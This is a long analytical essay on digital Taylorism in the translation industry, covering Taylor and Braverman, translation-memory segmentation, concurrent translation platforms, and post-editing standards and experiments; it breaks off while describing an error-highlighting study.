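# Digital Taylorism in the translation industry: task segmentation, piecework and professional identity under machine translation

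## How translation is bought and made, and what digital Taylorism means

Digital Taylorism is the use of software to break skilled work into small, standard, monitored tasks. The name comes from Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who published a programme of "scientific management" in 1911. In recent years scholars have applied the term to commercial translation, which covers manuals, contracts, websites, subtitles and most other text that companies and public bodies need in more than one language.

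Most commercial translators are freelancers. Estimates of the size of the profession start at 330,000 people worldwide, 70 percent of them women. Joss Moorkens (2020), a translation scholar at Dublin City University, takes these figures from a 2012 study for the European Commission. A growing number of translators receive texts in which a machine has already drafted every sentence. Moorkens and other critics see this as a return to Taylor's system of factory management, with software doing the foreman's job.

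### One job, from client to freelancer

Suppose a manufacturer needs a German version of the English manual for a pump. It can hire a translator itself, which makes it a direct client. Or it can go to an agency, a company that sells translation to clients and passes the work to freelancers. (The trade also uses the terms "language service company" and "language service provider".)

At the agency, a project manager loads the manual into translation software, which divides the text into segments, usually sentences. The software looks up each segment in a translation memory, a database of past segments paired with their translations. Last year's manual is in the database, so some sentences have an exact match. Others have a fuzzy match, a stored segment that is similar but not identical, with the similarity given as a percentage. For sentences with no useful match, the project manager runs machine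 translation (MT), using either a dedicated neural system or a large language model like those behind ChatGPT.

The agency then offers the job to a freelancer, stating the word count, deadline and price. The price is based on a word rate, usually counted on the source text, minus a match discount for segments that resemble stored ones. The freelancer who accepts opens a screen with English on one side and a mostly filled German column on the other. Much of the job is post-editing, which means correcting MT output to a required standard. The freelancer confirms the good segments but has to notice when a fluent one names the wrong valve. The effective hourly rate, which is what the freelancer earns per hour of work, depends on how bad the draft turns out to be. The agency stores the corrected segments for next year and delivers the manual to the client, who may never communicate with the translator.

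Researchers who study work use the term labour process for the way people organise and control a job, including who decides how to do it. In the pump example, the freelancer still chooses the German words, but other people have decided the software, the starting draft, the deadline and the price of each piece.

### Taylor's scientific management

Taylor's (1911) argument in *Principles of Scientific Management* starts from the complaint that managers knew less about the work than their workers did. He wrote that workers learned by watching the people around them, so a trade might have forty, fifty or a hundred ways of doing the same thing. Managers could offer incentives, but workers had good reason to hold back. When a man on piece rates worked harder and earned more, his employer tended to lower the price per piece, and after two or three cuts the man resolved to prevent any more. Taylor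 called this deliberate slowness "soldiering" and thought it almost universal.

Taylor's remedy was for managers to acquire the knowledge themselves. Observers would time and analyse every motion, compare the methods in use and identify the quickest. Managers would then select workers suited to that method and train them in it. Planning would move from the shop floor to an office, since Taylor held that planning and doing call for different types of people. The planners would set each worker's task at least a day ahead, specifying what to do, how to do it and exactly how long it should take. A worker who did the task properly within that time would earn 30 to 100 percent more than ordinary wages.

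Taylor's best-known illustration is the loading of pig iron at the Bethlehem Steel Company. A gang of about 75 men loaded an average of 12½ long tons per man per day, and Taylor's team calculated that a first-class man could load 47. They watched the gang for three or four days, picked out four men, looked into their histories, and chose one, whom Taylor calls Schmidt. They offered him $1.85 a day instead of $1.15, on condition that he lift, walk and rest exactly when a supervisor told him to. At 47 tons a day, output is nearly four times the old level and pay is 1.6 times, so the labour cost per ton falls from about 9 cents to about 4. These are Taylor's own figures, and he told the story to win converts.

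Taylor thought ordinary piecework was part of the problem, and called the pay system "merely one of the subordinate elements". He considered it more important to study the work beforehand and set a fixed task. A translator who takes on a whole book at a per-word rate and chooses the tools, order and pace is doing piecework, but not in a Taylorist way. Taylor also expected the firm to pay for the study of the work, train the worker and share part of the gain.

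### Braverman and the critics

Taylor presented his system as one in which employer and employee had the same interests. Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had worked in the steel industry before becoming an editor, described it as a transfer of power in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). The book started a debate about the labour process that has lasted fifty years.

On Braverman's reading, managers first gather the knowledge that workers hold. They then keep it to themselves, so that "conception" (working out what to do and how) happens in one place and "execution" in another. Finally, they use their monopoly of the knowledge to control each step of the job. The essential feature is that someone other than the worker has planned the work in advance. The written instruction card is incidental, and Schmidt never had one.

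Braverman argues that employers split up work to save money as well as to gain control. An employer who hires one craftsman for a whole job pays a craftsman's wage even for the easy parts. An employer who splits the job can give most of the parts to lower-paid workers. Braverman could quote Taylor in support. In an earlier book, *Shop Management*, Taylor looked forward to machines run by men "of smaller calibre and attainments", who would therefore cost less. The result is deskilling, a change in a job so that it requires less skill and judgement from the worker.

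Braverman reports Taylor's defence that workers moved up under his system, since the planning room enabled a labourer to do much of a machinist's work and the machinist could become a foreman. Braverman did not think this justified the system, but conceded that the effect on the working population as a whole was complicated, because separating out the planning creates a second workforce of planners, engineers and record-keepers. In translation, this workforce includes project managers and the engineers who maintain translation memories and MT systems. A trade can therefore lose skill in one job and gain it in another, but the gain does not help a worker in the first job who cannot move to the second.

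Other writers doubted that managers ever get so much control, or always want it. The sociologist Michael Burawoy worked as a machine operator in a Chicago engine plant in the 1970s and described the experience in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979). The operators treated their piece-rate targets as a game, which they called "making out". They used what discretion they had to win it, and by playing they willingly followed rules that the company profited from. Andrew Friedman, in *Industry and Labour* (1977), distinguished "direct control", which is close to Taylor's method, from "responsible autonomy", in which managers give workers status and discretion so that they will deal with problems that planners didn't foresee.

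Critics also complain that the workers in Braverman's account hardly fight back. Woodcock, Briley and colleagues (2026) trace this criticism in *Braverman and Class Composition* and partly answer it. Braverman described workers' hostility as a "subterranean stream" that surfaces when conditions allow, but he died two years after his book was published and never developed the idea. They also cite Cohen's 1987 objection that workers often care more about their pay and how hard they have to work than about control itself.

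These replies are quite persuasive for translation. An agency cannot write instructions in advance for every sentence, and one that wants a usable German manual depends on the freelancer to notice when a draft reads well but has the wrong meaning. So it may split the job and fix the price and deadline, but it still relies on the translator's judgement in every segment. On Cohen's view, translators may care most about whether the agency pays for that judgement.

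### Where the term comes from

The phrase "digital Taylorism" is older than the theory scholars now associate with it. The journalist Christian Parenti used it in 2001, in The Nation's *Big Brother's Corporate Cousin*, to describe electronic surveillance at work. Parenti described a call centre of the brokerage firm Charles Schwab, where large overhead screens showed thirty technicians how their productivity ranked, minute by minute. Drivers at the parcel company UPS carried a handheld computer that recorded their stops and the speed of each task. A researcher who had studied UPS for the drivers' union told Parenti that the real purpose was "stealing knowledge", so that the company could one day run the service with less skilled replacements during a strike. UPS said that the technology was meant to improve service and that the union had been involved throughout.

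The academic concept of digital Taylorism goes back to three British social scientists, Brown, Lauder and Ashton (2008). Their *Education, Globalisation and the Future of the Knowledge Economy* disputed governments' expectation that more university graduates would mean more well-paid jobs. Over three years they had interviewed 180 senior managers and executives at 20 transnational companies in finance, telecoms, electronics and cars, as well as policymakers in seven countries. They came to think that companies wanted to pay less for knowledge and had found they could do so by hiring graduates in cheaper countries and by standardising professional work, much as manufacturers had standardised wheels and windscreens so that any factory could make them.

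Brown and colleagues called the second strategy digital Taylorism, in contrast to an older, "mechanical" kind. In the twentieth century, managers captured what craft workers knew and built it into the assembly line. In the twenty-first, firms turn what professionals know into software procedures that other people can run from anywhere. A small group of employees keeps what Brown and colleagues call "permission to think", while the rest lose discretion. Control over their work is built into the software, which also lets managers monitor them from a distance.

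The three were more cautious about this than later users of the term have tended to be. They thought people often exaggerate how far companies can capture what knowledge workers know. They found it hard to predict how far the process would go and noted that firms still needed motivated staff. Their evidence also came from executives, who told them what companies were trying to do. That is good evidence of intention but weaker evidence of what then happened in employees' work.

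The Economist's *Digital Taylorism* (2015) brought the phrase to a general business readership. Research on what it is like to work under such systems grew more slowly. Liu (2022) still found relatively little of it, and several of the exceptions were case studies of Amazon.

### Moorkens's argument

Translators have used computers for decades without much talk of assembly lines. The software divided a text into segments, but the translator usually had the whole text and worked through it in order. According to *A tiny cog in a large machine* (Moorkens, 2020), large translation companies have begun to break the work into smaller chunks and to define and monitor each step rigidly. They took the idea from the technology industry and from predictions about "Industry 4.0", a label for the automated, networked factory.

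Moorkens wrote only that companies "have begun" to do this, mainly in work run through online platforms, workflows with many collaborators, and multimedia jobs with almost live deadlines. *Are working systems making the audiovisual translation industry less sustainable?* (Moorkens, 2021), written for an audiovisual translation conference, restates the case and gives subtitling for streaming services and the translation of mobile games as examples. Game developers release updates weekly, so translators receive new text every week. A translator may get a fragment of a few dozen lines and feel little ownership of the finished product. The 2021 paper refers to "some translation companies" and doesn't estimate how many translators work this way. The pump manual, which one freelancer translates as a whole document, is somewhere between the old arrangement and the one that worries Moorkens.

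Moorkens puts most stress on how translators' employment differs from that of workers at the technology firms where the method originated. Employees of those firms may work in small, measured tasks, but they have a salary, and the valuable ones may share in the gains. Most translators are freelancers, so the companies that use them save on social security, pensions, office space and equipment. A freelancer who depends on one agency has little protection if that agency changes its terms. When the work is divided into small, interchangeable parts, the agency can also replace one translator with another without interrupting it.

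In Moorkens's account, freelancers get a harsher deal than Taylor offered Schmidt, who earned 60 percent more for doing as he was told. A freelancer who performs well gets the next job. Mergers among agencies have also brought in shareholders, whose demands put pressure on freelancers' pay and security. Moorkens also disputes Taylor's premise that money alone motivates people, citing the psychologist Frederick Herzberg, who argued that pay can prevent discontent but motivation requires achievement and recognition.

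But freelance status also gives translators choices that Schmidt lacked, since his alternative to obeying was to go back to $1.15 a day. A translator can turn down a job, look for direct clients or work for several agencies at once, and Moorkens accepts that the system suits many who translate part-time or do not want a long relationship with one company. This freedom is of little use if there are no better buyers to go to, because freelancers then carry the risks of self-employment with little of the independence. If there are better buyers, a badly designed workflow is mostly the agency's problem, since it will lose its good translators.

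Moorkens proposes a moderate remedy that does not reject efficiency. Companies would put long-term returns first, or at least balance the needs of everyone involved, and translators and their teachers would help bring this about. Moorkens acknowledges that competition is an obstacle. An agency that gives up its reserve of freelancers, who wait unpaid for the next fast and cheap job, may become too expensive for the part of the market that cares most about speed and cost. In a later text, Moorkens extended the criticism from management to measurement, observing that highly technological translation depends on counting things and tends to focus on the separate elements at the expense of the whole.

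### A more radical version

Stefan Baumgarten and Carole Bourgadel, of the University of Graz, go much further than Moorkens. In *Digitalisation, neo-Taylorism and translation in the 2020s* (2023), they see exploitation that capitalism routinely produces, rather than a work system out of balance. They prefer the term "digital neo-Taylorism" and tie it to speed, efficiency and quantity. They associate speed with machine translation, efficiency with post-editing, and quantity with crowdsourcing, where an organisation breaks a text into very small units and shares them among many people, paid or unpaid. They argue that post-editing alienates translators in Marx's sense, by cutting them off from what their labour produces. Translators are victims of the system but also help to keep it going, because they need the income and because every correction they make can improve the machine.

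Moorkens writes mostly about how tasks are divided and supervised. Baumgarten and Bourgadel's most useful addition is to return to the gathering of workers' knowledge, which Taylor listed as the managers' first duty. They argue that machine translation does this on an enormous scale, because the systems learn from texts that people have translated. If they are right, translation resembles the original Taylorism more closely than the talk of small tasks and surveillance would suggest. Taylor needed a man with a stopwatch to find out what a worker knew, whereas a translator's finished work, paired with the source text, is already a written record of each decision.

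Baumgarten and Bourgadel's article offers little evidence about working conditions, as they acknowledge. They call it a "cursory critical discourse analysis", which means a quick reading of how people talk about a subject to identify underlying assumptions and power relations. They comment on a French translation school whose website says that post-editing has the wind in its sails, and on the smiling people pictured on crowdsourcing sites. They collected no data on pay, hours, tasks or monitoring. For their claim that digital forms of translation work produce a steady decline in wages, they cite a page of a French book about artificial intelligence. They report that an experienced translator produces 2,000 to 3,000 words a day without machine translation (MT) and around 7,000 with post-editing. These figures come partly from a trade publication and don't show who benefits from the extra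 speed. They also concede that doing without MT is impossible, given how much text people now want translated.

The meaning of digital Taylorism has shifted, so people who agree that translation has become Taylorised may mean different things. Penet, Walker and Lambert (2026), in *Love's labour's found?*, define the term by quoting Moorkens's phrase "monitoring and surveillance of workers", and don't mention splitting up the work. Their definition is close to Parenti's in 2001 but further from that of Brown and colleagues, who saw the capture of knowledge as central.

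### Six claims

The charge of digital Taylorism combines at least six claims about translation. Any of them could be true while others are false, so it helps to consider them separately.

- Agencies and platforms split the work up. Segments alone do not establish this, because a translator may still have the whole document and go through it in order. The claim is about people who get fragments, or who cannot see or change what surrounds them.
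- Judgement moves from the translator to the system. This is Braverman's deskilling. It would be false if correcting a machine's draft took as much skill as translating, or a different skill of equal difficulty.
- Pay follows the piece. Word rates are piece rates already, so the claim has force only if software lets buyers price the pieces more finely, and if translators earn less per hour as a result.
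- Agencies and platforms monitor translators while they work, beyond checking what they deliver. Software that could record every keystroke is no proof that anyone looks at the record or acts on it.
- Translators become interchangeable. If so, an agency should be able to replace one with another at no cost to the result, and experience or specialist knowledge should bring little advantage in bargaining.
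- The work loses its meaning for the people who do it. Here translators' own testimony counts for more than any description of a workflow, and it has to separate dislike of the task from dislike of the pay.

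## How software divides a text into segments

Software divides the pump manual into segments when a project manager imports the file, before the freelancer opens it. The freelancer usually had no part in choosing the rules it follows. Whether this is the kind of splitting that critics object to depends on how much of the text the freelancer receives and how easily the freelancer can depart from the segmentation.

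### From import to export

When it imports a file, the program separates the words from the layout and divides the text into segments. By default, it divides at full stops, colons, question and exclamation marks, tabs and paragraph marks, according to eCoLoTrain's *Segmentation rules*, part of a university course on translation technology. Full stops also follow abbreviations, so the program needs exceptions for those.

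The Localization Industry Standards Association (LISA), a trade body, set out a common format for these rules in its *SRX 2.0 Specification* (2008). At every gap between two characters, the program works down an ordered list of rules until one fits. That rule either makes a cut or forbids one, and the program ignores the rest of the list, so exceptions have to come before general rules. LISA's example is "The U.K. Prime Minister, Mr. Blair, was seen out with his family today". A simple rule to cut after a full stop and a space would break this sentence after "U.K." and "Mr.", so two exceptions at the top of the list forbid those cuts.

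Freelancers often cannot change these rules. In Phrase, a commercial translation platform, only administrators and project managers can even list them through the programming interface. memoQ, a rival product, applies its rules at import and cannot re-segment the document afterwards. Even without sentence rules, it starts a new segment at each new paragraph or spreadsheet cell, according to memoQ's *Project home* help page. A freelancer who runs the software for a direct client, however, chooses the rules alone.

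Next, the program looks up each segment in the translation memory. A file segmented differently from the memory will get lower-scoring matches or none, as Phrase warns its users. An agency with ten years of stored sentences therefore has a good reason to keep dividing texts into sentences.

The program then scores how closely each stored segment resembles the new one. Commercial products differ in the details, but a simple formula for a fuzzy match is:

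similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer segment)

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one segment into the other. Suppose last year's manual had "Close the inlet valve before starting the pump" and this year's has "Close the outlet valve before starting the pump". Each sentence has eight words and one word differs, so the similarity is 1 − 1/8, or 87.5 percent. If the program counts characters instead, changing "inlet" to "outlet" takes three edits. The longer sentence has 48 characters including spaces and the full stop, so the similarity is 1 − 3/48, or about 94 percent.

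"Shut the inlet valve prior to switching on the pump" means the same as last year's sentence, but its word-based score is only 50 percent, because five edits separate the two and the longer one has ten words. The sentence about the wrong valve scores much higher because the formula measures how much of the wording has changed. *Improving CAT Tools in the Translation Workflow* (2019) notes that most commercial systems match strings in this way and ignore similarity in meaning. The percentage also affects the freelancer's income, because agencies use it to set the match discount.

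The program can now fill the German column from the memory and MT. The project manager may lock approved segments so that the freelancer can read but not change them. When the freelancer has confirmed the others, the program exports the job by putting the German segments back into the original layout. Some translators see the finished page only then. One of the eight professionals interviewed for *The Impact of Text Presentation on Translator Performance* (Läubli, Simianer and colleagues, 2020) described the work before export as "going blind until you're done".

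### What gets lost between sentences

Suppose the pump manual contains this paragraph:

> The pump has a filter behind the cover. It collects sand. Clean it every month. Switch off the pump before you remove the cover.

German nouns have genders, and a pronoun has to agree with its noun. The German translation of "It collects sand" begins with *er* if "it" is the filter and *sie* if it is the pump. A translator who receives only this sentence has to guess. Once the memory holds "Clean it every month" with a masculine pronoun, that translation will also come up as an exact match wherever the sentence recurs, even in a manual where "it" is the pump. Some programs reduce the risk of a wrong pronoun by also checking whether the preceding segment is the same.

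The word "cover" occurs in the first and last sentences. *Abdeckung* and *Deckel* are both reasonable translations within a single segment, but if both appear in the finished paragraph, the reader may look for two different parts.

Rhythm and order are harder to protect, even for a translator who has the whole manual open. The two short sentences in the middle might read better in German as one. Many programs let the translator merge segments, but this takes extra steps, and the merged segment will not match either sentence when it appears alone next year. The warning to switch off the pump would be more useful before the instruction to clean the filter, but to move it, the translator would have to type its German version opposite "Clean it every month". The memory would then store the two as translations of each other, so it is easier to leave the sentences where they are.

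One translator interviewed by Läubli and colleagues similarly complained that moving material between sentences was theoretically possible, but merging and splitting segments was so annoying that the translator felt tied to the system's divisions. Läubli and colleagues also cite earlier research in which sentence-by-sentence display led translators to make fewer changes to sentence structure.

### Isolated strings

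Unlike the pump manual, the text in an app or a game often does not reach one freelancer as a complete document. Developers keep its menu labels and messages in a list, where each piece of text, called a string, has its own identifier. When they release an update, the translation system compares the new list with the old one and sends out only the new or changed strings.

A translator may therefore receive the single word "Open". In German this could be *Öffnen*, if it labels a button that opens a file, or *Geöffnet*, if it tells the user that a file is already open. The translator can tell which is meant if someone provides a screenshot or a note from the developer.

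Alchemy Software's *Configuring segmentation rules*, a guide to a program for translating software, gives an example of why companies like short segments. A string contains three sentences about a black cat, the second of which is "He is sleeping on the sofa". If the developer changes that sentence, a translator needs to review only that one if the program has split the string into sentences, but all three if it hasn't. Splitting the string saves work, but it also separates the pronoun from the noun it refers to. A German translator who sees only the second sentence will probably write *er*, although an earlier translator may have called the cat *die Katze*, which is feminine.

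A segment can also end in the middle of a sentence. The *Custom Segmentation* guide for Crowdin, a platform that many software companies use, shows how to divide a single sentence into two strings. According to Phrase's *Project Management* guide, whoever creates a job in Phrase can also limit the length of each translated segment, in characters or as a percentage of the source. Subtitles need such limits because they have to fit on the screen.

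### Several translators in one text

Concurrent translation also divides the segments among several translators, who work on the same text at once through an online platform, often while an editor checks what they have confirmed. Some platforms use "split and assign", where each translator gets a block of segments. Others use "first come, first served", where translators take segments from a common pool, so a translator's next sentence may be far from the previous one in the text.

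Gough, Temizöz and colleagues (2023), in *CONTRA Concurrent Translation on Collaborative Platforms*, surveyed 804 translators who had worked this way. Forty-eight percent did not prefer it, 35 percent were neutral and 17 percent preferred it. Respondents complained of time pressure and poor pay, and some compared the experience to a "horse race" or a "shark tank". Sixty-three percent thought it increased competition. But 62 percent reported learning from their peers, and some liked the flexible hours and the lower stress of sharing responsibility.

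*Translation process in concurrent, collaborative workflows* (Temizöz and Gough, 2024) uses the same survey to examine how the work itself changes. Fifty-nine percent of the translators said they worked differently in concurrent mode. On an ordinary job, 60 percent produce a fairly solid draft, revise as they go and then spend some more time revising at the end. In a shared text, many described skipping the first read-through, looking up fewer terms and confirming segments before they were ready, because someone else might take the next one. One translator skipped segments that would need research, which they would never do on a text of their own.

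Because the translation memory updates live, a hasty draft that is confirmed too early may appear minutes later as a match on a colleague's screen. The first translator may not be able to correct it. Fifty-six percent of respondents said they could not change a segment after the editor had confirmed it, and one believed that the platform would count a correction as a mistake. But translators gave conflicting answers about the same platforms, and Temizöz and Gough suspect that some had never learned what the software allowed.

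The researchers surveyed translators about their perceptions in spring 2020 and did not observe them at work. About 70 percent of the answers came through one platform, Motaword, which uses the first-come system. Among translators on first-come work, 75 percent said that concurrent translation increased competition, compared with 45 percent of those on split-and-assign work. This fits the idea that the race for segments causes the harm, but everyone in the first-come group used only Motaword, so something else about that platform could explain part of the difference.

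Even in this sample, 70 percent spent a fifth of their working time or less on concurrent translation, and Gough and colleagues conclude that it is not a mainstream workflow. Critics are right that platforms break up texts so that the translator no longer handles the whole, but it would be wrong to treat this as normal for freelancers in 2020.

### An experiment with sentences and whole documents

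Even a translator who works alone on a complete text may be worse off when the software displays it in separate boxes. Läubli and colleagues tested this at Lilt, a company that makes translation software, with 20 professional English-to-German translators. They describe the study as the first controlled evaluation of the design.

Each translator spent a full working day on news articles, using four displays. Two put every sentence in its own box and two showed continuous text. Within each pair, one display placed the German beside the English and the other placed it underneath. The translators did three tasks:

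- They copied out English texts, which tests the mechanical part of reading and typing.
- They looked for planted errors within sentences, such as missing or repeated words.
- They revised whole articles, each containing a wrong pronoun or a wrongly translated name that they could detect only by reading the surrounding sentences.

The ranges below cover the two layouts of each view.

| Task and measure | Sentence view | Document view |
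|---|---|---|
| Copying, words per hour | 2,523–2,639 | 2,460–2,463 |
| Finding errors within sentences, seconds per text | 114–124 | 146–154 |
| Wrong pronouns corrected | 38–48% | 57–58% |
| Wrong names corrected | 62–76% | 67–71% |

Translators copied text and found errors within sentences faster in sentence view, and were no less accurate at either task, though the gain in copying speed was small, about 5 percent. When revising, they corrected more wrong pronouns if they could see continuous text, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The choice between sentences and continuous text made no significant difference to how many wrong names they corrected or how fast they revised. They did revise articles with a wrong name faster when the German was beside the English than when it was underneath.

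The pronoun result deserves some weight despite the p-value, because wrong pronouns are the error one would expect segmentation to hide, and the document view was a clumsy prototype. Its two panes scrolled separately, and one translator called one version "a scrolling and matching nightmare". But even in document view the translators missed more than four in ten of the wrong pronouns, and seeing the whole text helps only if they have time to read it carefully.

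Läubli and colleagues recommend keeping the segmented view and adding an editable view of continuous text, especially for revision. Several of their interviewees had asked to switch between the two. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment covered one language pair and one kind of text, and that real translation mixes the three tasks.

### The case for segments

Translators have their own reasons to like segments. If a safety warning occurs forty times in the pump manual, the freelancer translates it once and the program supplies the other thirty-nine in identical words. Before translation memories, translators had to search old files for the phrase they had used last time. The introduction to a 2024 special issue on translation technology, *Mean machines?*, says the software improves consistency and efficiency and makes large collaborative projects easier. It acknowledges that segmentation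 blurs context, but says most translators now seem to have embraced the tools.

The experiment is better evidence of approval than widespread use, since an agency can require translators to use the software. After trying all four displays, 13 of the 20 translators preferred the one with each German sentence under its English source, and only four chose a document view. Some of the eight interviewees also said that segments helped them focus or keep their place. One thought a whole-document editor would be a step backwards, with translators again jumping between two long texts and losing their place.

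The defence of segmentation is sound for a translator who has the complete text and can overrule the software. Segments then work much like a ruler under a line of print. The defence is weaker where the agency requires translators to keep stored matches, because the translation memory reproduces old mistakes as well as good solutions. It hardly applies to a translator who receives twelve strings from an app without the surrounding text that would make them easy to translate.

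### Tools that read whole documents

In 2020 the commercial MT systems that drafted translations still translated one sentence at a time, according to Läubli and colleagues. A large language model can take in a whole document, and Moorkens's *'I am not a number'* mentions reports that such models handle context better. The first sentence of the filter paragraph gives such a model the information it needs to choose the right pronoun in the second, so the translator should have fewer errors of this kind to correct.

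The new tools still present the text to translators in segments. Temizöz and Gough discuss Bureauworks, a platform that by 2024 combined translation memory, MT, glossaries and language models. The translator still worked through pre-processed segments, but with more suggestions to choose from. In the presentation they cite, a speaker described how preparation, drafting and revision could happen in a single pass over each segment. Temizöz and Gough compare this to concurrent translation, where time pressure already leads translators to combine these stages.

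Two sources from late 2026 suggest that software still divides texts into segments. The Phrase guide, which the company last reviewed in September, describes a system that segments texts at import and relies on the translation memory being segmented the same way. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes software that uses a language model to look for translation errors. Its developers received the text in paragraph-sized pieces and split them into sentences, partly because a model tends to skip material when given a long input. They reassembled the document for a separate consistency check.

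This is close to what Läubli and colleagues recommended for people, who would use single sentences to look for local errors and the whole text to check how the sentences connect. An agency could give its freelancers both views. It would probably still keep the text divided into segments, because its translation memory and match discounts depend on them.

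## How post-editing changes the translator's task

A translator working from English into German has to write a German sentence for each empty segment, while a post-editor is given a machine-translated sentence and has to decide whether it is good enough. Both need to understand the English and write good German. Whether post-editing is deskilled work depends on how many decisions remain for the post-editor and how hard they are.

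### The procedure and the standard

For each segment, the post-editor reads the English and the draft, compares them, corrects any errors and confirms the result. Post-editors differ in which text they read first. Guerberof Arenas (2013), in *What do professional translators think about post-editing?*, asked 24 translators how they dealt with fuzzy matches, which need similar treatment. Nineteen frequently or always read the source first, and six frequently or always started with the stored translation. Reading the source first is probably safer, since reading a fluent German sentence first may lead someone to see the same meaning in the English.

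Errors have become harder to notice. When MT was much cruder, one of Guerberof Arenas's translators complained that "some segments are disastrous", but such segments are easy to spot. Olohan (2021) warns in *Post-editing* that neural systems make unpredictable errors in sentences that read convincingly, so post-editors can overlook them.

Post-editors also have to decide what to leave alone. Agencies usually want them to keep as much of the draft as possible, because unnecessary changes take time. A correct sentence may therefore stay even if the post-editor would never have written it.

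ISO 18587, the 2017 international standard for post-editing, distinguishes two levels. Full post-editing should give a result "comparable to a product obtained by human translation", while light post-editing aims for a "merely comprehensible text". Olohan doubts that translators can switch between the two as easily as these definitions suggest. Light post-editing seems to matter much less in practice, and the standard's detailed requirements cover only full post-editing. Olohan also thinks "human translation" is an unhelpful target, since human translations are not always good.

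In *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation*, Moorkens, Way and Lankford (2025) sensibly suggest matching the amount of automation to a text's value, risk and shelf life. An online review may need no human attention, but a hospital's instructions to patients and the safety warnings in a pump manual need a lot.

An international working group has been revising the standard since October 2023. According to Crossley's *ISO 18587*, an article for Britain's Association of Translation Companies, the new version keeps both levels but lets the customer's specifications determine which one applies. It also helps project managers decide whether a text is suitable for post-editing. The group expected to publish in October 2026, but the German standards body, DIN (2026), was still inviting comments on the draft until 11 November. The draft's title refers to "non-human translation output" instead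 of machine translation, to include language models. The table of contents published by DIN lists annexes on automated post-editing and automated quality estimation, but according to DIN's summary, the requirements apply only to human post-editing.

*APEX-VW* (2026), a collection of post-edited healthcare documents, illustrates what full post-editing involves today. Four systems, including DeepL and a version of GPT-5, drafted Spanish translations in April 2026. Two professional linguists post-edited the drafts to a publishable standard, and a third proofread the results and made the terminology consistent.

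### One sentence, translated and post-edited

Suppose the pump manual contains this instruction:

> If the pump runs dry, switch it off and let it cool for at least 30 minutes before removing the cover.

Here is an invented machine draft with two faults, followed by two ways of correcting it and a translation by someone who has not seen the draft.

| Version | German text |
|---|---|
| Machine draft | Wenn die Pumpe trocken läuft, schalten Sie sie aus und lassen Sie sie 30 Minuten abkühlen, bevor Sie den Deckel entfernen. |
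| Light post-editing | Wenn die Pumpe trocken läuft, schalten Sie sie aus und lassen Sie sie mindestens 30 Minuten abkühlen, bevor Sie den Deckel entfernen. |
| Full post-editing | Wenn die Pumpe trocken läuft, schalten Sie sie aus und lassen Sie sie mindestens 30 Minuten abkühlen, bevor Sie die Abdeckung entfernen. |
| Fresh translation | Bei Trockenlauf die Pumpe ausschalten und vor dem Entfernen der Abdeckung mindestens 30 Minuten abkühlen lassen. |

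The draft is fluent German but leaves out "at least" (*mindestens*). It also uses *Deckel* for "cover", while the rest of the manual uses *Abdeckung*. A light post-editor adds *mindestens*, because without it someone could get burned, but might leave *Deckel*, because the reader will probably understand it. A full post-editor corrects both and keeps 19 of the draft's 21 words.

Word for word, the fresh translation means "In case of dry running, switch off the pump and, before removal of the cover, let cool for at least 30 minutes". The translator has turned the "if" clause into a phrase, used the impersonal form common in German technical instructions, and moved the mention of the cover ahead of the waiting time. This version has 16 words, compared with 22 after full post-editing, and avoids using *Sie* or *sie* ("you" or "it") five times in one sentence.

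A post-editor could make the same choices, but only by deleting nearly the whole draft, which is not wrong on any of these points. The post-editor therefore keeps the machine's sentence structure, form of address and order of information unless they seem bad enough to change. The remaining work is mostly checking. Noticing the missing "at least" takes the same knowledge of English and German as translating does, but less practice in composing German sentences.

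This loss is easy to exaggerate. A client's style guide may require *Sie*, which limits the translator's freedom with or without a machine. A project manager can also tell a language model to use the impersonal form throughout, which would give the post-editor a better draft. But the project manager would then be making a decision that used to be the translator's, much as Taylor's planning office decided how Schmidt should lift pig iron.

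### Experiments before 2025

Much of the best-known research on post-editing is dated because the researchers tested systems much weaker than today's. It is still useful for distinguishing things people often confuse, such as speed and effort.

Guerberof Arenas's 24 translators had post-edited from English into Spanish in a larger productivity experiment. Of the 20 who answered a question about effort, eight said that post-editing took more effort than reviewing a human translation, six said it took the same effort and four said it took less. Yet most of those who found it harder had worked faster with MT segments than with fuzzy matches. One translator disliked MT because it seemed to slow the work down, but had worked faster with it. People can find a task more tiring and still finish it faster, so word counts alone are poor evidence that a job has become easier.

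The economist Ali Merali ran a much larger experiment, published in 2024 as *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Three hundred professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, either unaided or with one of thirteen language models of different sizes. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators finished 12.3 percent faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. They also earned 16.1 percent more per minute, but that figure includes the experiment's bonuses, so it doesn't show what agencies would pay.

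Merali found that the gain in speed was four times as large for less skilled translators, which is the study's most important result for the deskilling debate. If a better model helps weaker translators most, skill makes less difference to how fast the work gets done. That gives employers a reason to hire cheaper translators, as Braverman's theory would predict. But the speed result does not show that a weaker translator with a good model is as reliable as an expert with the same model when the draft contains a subtle mistake.

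Literary translation is a harder test of post-editing. *Creativity in translation* (2022), by Ana Guerberof-Arenas and Antonio Toral, compares raw MT, post-edited MT and unaided translation of a Kurt Vonnegut short story from English into Catalan and Dutch. They identified places that call for a creative solution, checked how often each version departed from a literal rendering, and took errors into account, since a novel but wrong translation does not count as creative. The unaided translations scored highest, followed by post-edited MT and then raw MT. The MT output tended to be literal, and the post-editors kept too many of its literal solutions. Expert reviewers often thought the post-edited text was unfit for publication.

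Readers may not notice the difference. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, published in 2020, 88 people each read one Catalan version of a story. The unaided translation was more creative than the post-edited one, but readers' engagement and enjoyment did not differ statistically significantly between the two. Raw MT did significantly worse.

The two creativity studies used neural systems that predate ChatGPT. A modern language model can produce several versions of a sentence and follow instructions about style, so its drafts can be less literal. But the pump example shows how a draft can limit a translator's choices even when there is little wrong with it. A better draft could limit those choices further, because it gives the post-editor fewer reasons to start again.

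### Highlighting likely errors

If post-editors overlook errors in fluent sentences, software might help by pointing out suspicious words. Quality estimation usually scores a whole segment, but it can also mark the words most likely to be wrong. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested this with 42 professional translators. Twenty-four post-edited English social media posts and medical abstracts, half into Italian and half into Dutch. The other 18 helped produce the highlights or judged the results.

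The 24 worked on the same 64 documents under four conditions, with three translators per condition in each language:

- One group had no highlights.
- Another saw errors predicted by a model that had learned from human annotations.
- A third saw words about which the MT system itself had been uncertain.
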